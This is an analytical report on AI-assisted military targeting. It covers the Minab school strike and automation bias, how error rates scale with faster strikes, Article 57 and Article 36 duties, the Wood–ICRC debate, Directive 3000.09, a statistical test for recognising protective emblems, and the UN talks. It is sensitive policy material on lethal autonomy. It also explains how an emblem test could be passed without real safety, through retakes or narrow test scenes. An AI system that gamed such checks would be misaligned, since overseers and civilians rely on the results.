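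If the officials are right, this was an omission error caused by automation bias. The staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound, although the software may never have checked whether its record was out of date. Few specialists were left to make that check, because Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials said no such specialist had reviewed the site; a review was not mandatory.

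### Who has confirmed what about Minab

Stewart and Ali (2026) recall in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military investigation had found US forces likely responsible for the strike. The administration has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

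The Pentagon has not released its own inquiry. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months and that senior officials planned to delay the report until after the elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic, still described the causes as undisclosed.

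The role of AI in the Minab school strike is disputed. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes officials who told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". Sources later told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI had contributed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school.

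These accounts are compatible. People failed to update the record, the software passed on the wrong classification, and other people trusted the result. Without the inquiry's report, we cannot tell how much difference the software made. Staff working from the same database without Maven would have started with the same error, though they might have had fewer targets and more time to check each one.

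### What might have saved the school

No one has reported that the school displayed a protective emblem. A missile with the "minimally-just" software that Galliott and Scholz propose could in principle have recognised the building as a school and, because the planners did not expect one there, turned away. But a football pitch or painted markings on the ground would look very thin from a missile approaching at a low angle. Recognising the school in a current satellite image before launch would have been much easier. A check against a no-strike list would have worked only if the school had been on it.

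A doubt flag would have helped if it had concerned the record rather than the image. A program that read "IRGC facility" in the main database could have assigned full confidence to the target and still been wrong. A simple rule, without AI, could have sent the target back for review because no one had confirmed its use in recent years. If 200 of 1,000 targets had old records and an analyst needed 15 minutes to check each against a new image, the checks would take 50 hours of work, or five hours for ten analysts.

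Palantir has reportedly since changed its software to re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. This is useful, but the software can only compare sources it can access. If the analysts' notes from 2019 had stayed in an unconnected system, they would not have triggered a flag, although a comparison with newer satellite images could still have exposed the error.

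A human reviewer might well have recognised the site as a school, given a current image and enough time to look at it. Officials agreed that it openly operated as one. It had stood in the same place for years, so a planner could have checked it the day before. A drone crew watching a man dig beside a road has less time, because he may be gone in ten minutes, and no satellite image can show whose side he is on.

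Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works well in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". Iran's fixed bases seem to fit that description. But the school in Minab was in plain view, and even software that recognised buildings perfectly would not have prevented the strike unless someone had used it to check the database.

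### More strikes at the same error rate

A faster process can kill more civilians by mistake without becoming any less accurate:

wrong strikes = number of strikes × share of strikes that are wrong

If a force carries out 100 strikes a month and 10% hit the wrong people, it makes 10 mistakes a month. If software lets it carry out 300 strikes a month at the same error rate, it makes 30. To keep the number at 10, it would have to cut the error rate to about 3.3%. A commander who reported only the error rate could truthfully say that accuracy had not changed, even though three times as many strikes had hit the wrong people.

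72news.ru reports the Pentagon's figure of 13,000 targets hit in the first weeks of the war in Iran. The share hit by mistake is unknown, but even one in 1,000 would mean 13 mistaken strikes. The mistaken strike in Minab killed more than 150 people.

Where targets are fixed and known in advance, as most of Iran's bases were, a supporter of faster targeting could reasonably argue that speed does not change the total number of mistakes. If the enemy has 300 lawful targets and the force intends to strike them all, it will strike the same 300 whether finding them takes one month or three. Finding them faster might also end the war sooner, which could save civilians from other dangers.

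It is weaker in a counterinsurgency, where the list of targets has no obvious end. Officers usually strike the clearest cases first, so the evidence tends to get worse as they work down the list. In this invented example, a force strikes suspects in batches of 100, starting with those it is most sure about.

| Suspects struck | Wrong in the latest 100 | Wrong in total | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
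| 100 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| 200 | 10 | 15 | 7.5% |
| 300 | 20 | 35 | 11.7% |

Tripling the number of strikes multiplies the mistakes by seven, even though the program rates each suspect as accurately as before. The Israeli officer who recalled attacking "at a lower threshold" on days without enough targets was describing the pressure to find more. A minimum standard of evidence would prevent such attacks, but on some days the force would then strike no one.

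### Why no one can yet say whether people or machines err more

None of these cases is a matched trial, in which people and software judge the same targets under the same conditions. The comparison in which soldiers outperformed Maven at identifying tanks comes closer, but its results may not apply to identifying people, and the published figures don't include false alarms.

Errors in the field also involve both people and software. In Barisha, software reportedly found the vehicle and a person ordered the attack. In Minab, people kept an incorrect record, software passed it on, and people approved the target. Assigning each error to either the human or the machine would be arbitrary. It is more useful to ask what the same staff would have done without the software, which a trial could test by comparing staff who use it with staff who don't.

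An army could run such a trial by choosing at random which drone teams receive a new version first, then comparing the harm from their strikes with the harm from the other teams' strikes. Suppose 14% of strikes harm civilians without the software, about the rate in Somalia before Maven, and the software halves that to 7%. By the usual statistical standards, the trial would need about 300 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the software only reduced the rate to 10%, the trial would need about 1,000 in each group. The Somalia comparison had 64 strikes in one group and 153 in the other.

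The trial would also need an independent count of the dead, because critics would have good reason to doubt a finding that the software was safe if it relied on the military's count. In Somalia, Airwars' lower estimate is about 18 times the number that US forces admit. There would be particular reason for doubt where the military counts a dead man as an "enemy killed in action" until someone proves otherwise.

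The teams would also have to follow the same rules of engagement. Otherwise, as with the Somalia figures, no one could separate the effect of the software from the effect of the rules.

### The case that AI could reduce harm

Some people who work on protecting civilians think AI could help. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit that campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that it could help "militaries improve their track record on civilian casualties", as long as humans remain accountable. A Palantir spokesperson went further, telling Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply contains no figures to support this.

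The human errors are the best argument for AI. Maven quickly detected the shepherd whom an analyst had been slow to notice, and a program that only detected people near a target could have given the crew in Kabul a chance to notice the child who was visible two minutes before the launch. Such a program would not have to identify fighters, and a false alarm would usually require only a second look.

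Minab is another example of where software could help, by comparing every entry in a targeting database with new satellite images and reporting new walls, playgrounds or entrances. People could do this for a few hundred sites but would struggle to do it continually for many thousands. The software would not need to approve or recommend any strike.

In both of these uses, the software helps find reasons not to attack. The Intercept reports that Maven's goals include finding more targets and speeding up the targeting cycle. The same detector can serve either purpose, so the effect on civilians depends partly on how commanders use the time it saves. If it cuts the work on a target from three hours to 20 minutes, a team could spend another hour checking that target and still finish sooner than before, or prepare nine targets in the time one used to take.

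## What the law and test standards require

No treaty requires a weapon to recognise a red cross, signal that a classification is uncertain or wait for human approval before it fires. These measures would be compulsory only if a more general duty required them in a particular situation. The two main candidates, both in Additional Protocol I, are the duty to take precautions before an attack and the duty to review new weapons.

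### Feasible precautions

Under Article 57 of the Protocol, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that keep incidental harm to civilians as low as feasible, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations.

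The ICRC draws two conclusions for autonomous weapons. First, a technical feature does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions, so a commander could not cite an emblem detector as proof of compliance. Second, attackers cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that their weapon made it impossible if they could have used a different weapon. If one weapon fires too fast for anyone to intervene, and another could do the same job while leaving time for a human to check, the law may require the second. This comes close to making deferral to a human compulsory, but only where a suitable alternative is available.

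### Who is bound

The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it. The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan have not. According to an automatic UN transcript, Turkey's delegate told the UN talks in September 2026 that Turkey is not a party either. For these states, any such duty has to come from customary law.

Customary law also matters for states that have joined the Protocol when they fight insurgents, because the treaty on internal wars has no equivalent of Article 57. The ICRC's study of customary law includes the same precautions and applies them to both international and internal wars. Just Security refers to a US obligation under Article 57 and the corresponding customary rule, but only the customary rule binds the United States.

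States can dispute what customary law requires. Turkey, for example, said it would accept the text of the UN experts' report but did not acknowledge that the wording reflected settled customary law.

### When emblem recognition becomes a duty

Just Security calls emblem recognition a "feasible precaution ignored". It argues that attackers must use software to recognise emblems, because this is now possible and they must take all feasible precautions.

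The argument is convincing when a commander already has a working detector. If switching it on uses no extra resources and it rarely gives false alarms, a commander who leaves it off without a reason has skipped a feasible check. The same applies to a choice between two missiles that differ only in whether they have a detector. But if the detector wrongly stops one lawful strike in 20, the commander can weigh that military disadvantage, and a detector that relies on an ordinary camera may be useless at night.

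It is harder to show that an army must develop or buy a detector. Many of the duties in Article 57 fall on the people who plan or decide on an attack, and they can use only the equipment they have. A government that could afford detectors but chose not to buy them may have acted badly, but the article does not clearly forbid that choice. An army can also verify targets in other ways, such as by checking a no-strike list, though it would be hard to justify relying on a list it knew to be incomplete.

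The feasibility standard therefore requires commanders to use good detectors they already have, but does not clearly require governments to acquire them. A specific rule on procurement or testing would fill that gap.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 requires a state developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider how the armed forces normally expect to use the weapon. The ICRC argues that reviewers can make this determination only if they can understand, predict and explain how the weapon behaves.

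A weapon only has to be lawful to pass a legal review, even if engineers could have made it safer. An ordinary bomb cannot recognise a hospital, but it can pass because a commander can aim it at a military target. A missile without an emblem detector can pass for the same reason.

Reviewers might still make approval depend on a safeguard. If tests showed that a weapon mistook ambulances for troop carriers, they could approve it only for use at sea, or only with a working detector.

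Frequent software changes make reviews harder. In the ICRC's view, a state must repeat the review whenever a modification changes how the weapon works or what effects it has. If engineers retrained a weapon's recogniser overnight, as Maven's engineers did with theirs in 2022, the weapon might need another review. Maven itself only advises people, so it is less clear that Article 36 covers it.

### Must the weapon itself distinguish?

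Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics of military technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters binds the people who use a weapon. Rifles and bombs cannot tell the two apart, and the law does not require them to. A commander has to know a weapon's weaknesses and avoid using it where they would make the attack unlawful.

He gives the example of an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. He assumes the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone that selects its own targets. The drone recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five civilians.

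Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and must use it unless there is an overriding military reason to keep it for another mission. Wood argues that a drone is not an agent and cannot carry out an attack in the legal sense, so the attacker is the human, who has directed the drone at a headquarters. This is Wood's reply to the objection that the drone aims at civilians, whereas the bomb kills them incidentally.

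If he is right, the false positives that an attacker expects from a machine count as incidental harm, which is lawful if it is not excessive and the attacker has taken feasible precautions. The ICRC disagrees. It treats each strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that began when a human activated the weapon, so the user must make sure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful.

Wood and the ICRC reach different conclusions about nearly the same case. Wood says an anti-tank weapon that may also hit construction vehicles can be used lawfully if destroying the tanks is important enough and no more discriminate weapon is available. The ICRC considers a weapon that targets troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. It calls this use an indiscriminate attack, which the law prohibits however valuable the target is.

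Wood's strongest point is that a rule forbidding the drone but allowing the bomb would mean more dead civilians in his example. The ICRC's best answer is that the attacker might be able to send the same drone with a human operator who approved each shot. That person might recognise the mop, and the duty to take precautions might require using the drone this way. Wood's comparison with the bomb applies again if the radio link fails inside the building.

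His example also depends on people having already identified the building as a headquarters. In a counterinsurgency, a commander might want to send the drone to search a village for fighters, but a village as a whole is not a military objective. Without the drone, the commander might not attack at all, so its mistakes could cause deaths that would otherwise not have happened.

Wood accepts that a machine probably can't, in practice, tell fighters from civilians in such a war when nobody is fighting. He points out that humans have the same problem and often have to hold fire until someone takes part in hostilities. A cautious machine would also wait, checking whether a person is armed and using the weapon against friendly troops or protected people. This would spare the farmer with digging tools, but also a man burying a bomb with the same tools. Wood thinks such a machine would be unlikely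 to hit protected people, though it could still mistake a villager defending his home from looters for an insurgent.

### The limits the ICRC wants

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. The user of such a weapon has to judge whether a strike is lawful before knowing whom it will hit. A soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or losing consciousness, and the ICRC doubts that a stored target profile can account for every sign of this. Even the white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate.

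Wood replies that the law protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, and that machines can recognise clear signs such as raised hands. He adds that attackers are judged on the information reasonably available to them, so a pilot is held to a lower standard than an infantryman a few metres from the target. But he accepts that a weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier would be unlawful, because the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

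The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons that attack objects to target only those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Such objects remain military objectives after the weapon is activated, whereas a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying families by the afternoon. The ICRC also wants limits on how long such a weapon operates, over what area and how many times it can strike, and wants it used only where there are no civilians. A human should be able to supervise it and switch it off. Where this is not feasible, the weapon should destroy or disable itself.

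Such limits have precedents. A 1907 treaty required certain naval mines to become harmless once their user lost control of them. In 1997 most states agreed to ban landmines that a person sets off, but did not place the same ban on anti-vehicle mines.

Wood has the better case on whether existing law already bans autonomous weapons as a class. The ICRC itself wants new rules because it thinks existing law does not answer every question these weapons raise. But its proposed limits would be much more useful to people in a counterinsurgency, because they would not leave each commander to judge how many false positives are acceptable.

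### The Pentagon's directive

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. According to Just Security, it also requires a legal review when the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous weapon.

The 2023 text also requires a weapon to break off an engagement or get further input from its operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. This is a form of compulsory deferral, but doubt about whether someone is a civilian does not trigger it. A weapon that misidentified a target with 99% confidence could stay within all these limits and never have to get operator input.

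Just Security still treated the directive as binding in April 2026, although Tan's article that year described a dispute inside the Pentagon over its definitions. The directive is department policy, so the department can change it without a treaty or an act of Congress. Its rules are written for weapons, so they protect less against errors in software that only recommends targets.

### A pass/fail test for emblems

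Just Security found that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers and other humanitarian actors, and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. It proposes that the Pentagon's operational testers show algorithms scenes containing protective emblems and pass those that do not recommend a strike. Before using a system, regional commanders would also have to confirm that testers had checked it against local aid organisations and civilian conditions.

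Just Security does not say how many scenes the test should contain. Suppose the developer claims that the algorithm misses fewer than 1% of emblems. If it really missed exactly 1%, and the trials were independent, the chance of no misses in n trials would be

0.99^n.

If a system missed 1% of protective markings, its chance of making no errors in 299 independent trials would be just below 5%. About 300 trials without an error would therefore support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the miss rate is below 1%. To support a miss rate below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 error-free trials.

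The test is strict, so even good algorithms can fail it:

| True miss rate | Chance of passing 299 trials without an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | Almost none |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |

Testers could allow one miss if they increased the number of trials to 473. They would also have to limit retakes, because an algorithm with a true miss rate of 1% would have about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts, even if every attempt used new images.

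The trials need to be separate cases, because 300 frames of one ambulance are closer to a single trial than to 300. They also need to cover the conditions in which the system will operate. Three emblems, two kinds of camera and three distances make 18 combinations, so 300 trials spread evenly would give each about 17. Seventeen trials without an error support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 16%, so the algorithm could be poor at recognising a distant red crescent at night and still pass. Running 300 trials on each combination would take 5,400 in total.

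A program that never recommended a strike would pass a test made up only of scenes with protective emblems, so testers would also need scenes with lawful targets. A program that ignores emblems could still pass if it recommends strikes only on tanks and no test scene shows a red cross on anything resembling a tank. A better test would start with scenes in which the program recommends a strike, add an emblem to each, and check whether it still recommends the strike.

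Even this improved test would cover only the algorithm's own recommendations. It would not show whether the algorithm warns people who have themselves chosen a marked building as a target, or whether they would heed the warning. It would also leave out everyone who carries no marking. To test how well an algorithm protects farmers, for example, the Pentagon would need scenes of farmers with shovels and sprayers, and a separate limit on how often the algorithm may misclassify them as fighters.

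Just Security also recommends that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose which algorithms played a part in incidents of civilian harm, including software that only advised people. Testers could use those incidents to find scenes their tests had left out.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

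The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does. It also limited targets to objects that are military by nature, a rule the group had dropped by the following summer. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to restore the rule and to ban weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact.

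The summer draft required tests in realistic and varied conditions, and required the functions that identify and select targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists two further safeguards in the draft: only a human could change the weapon's target and mission parameters, and it would be possible to deactivate the weapon.

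States disagreed about the wording on human control. The United States wanted flexibility in the text, including on how people exercise their judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. By September the group was discussing the phrase "control and human judgment". Greece said it could accept this because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey stated for the record that the text did not require constant direct control, and that a weapon could act by itself within limits a human had already authorised.

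The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 5 September. The report, which Reuters notes is non-binding, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final changes removed all references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. These deletions matter for false positives because rules on design and reliability would have given testers a basis for demanding error rates.

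The treaty's review conference in November then had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules, as Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. On 21 November, states agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument. The expert group will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately, and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN resolution the month before.

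Any binding agreement the group produces would apply only to states that join it, and would probably not cover Maven or Lavender, which only supply information to people.
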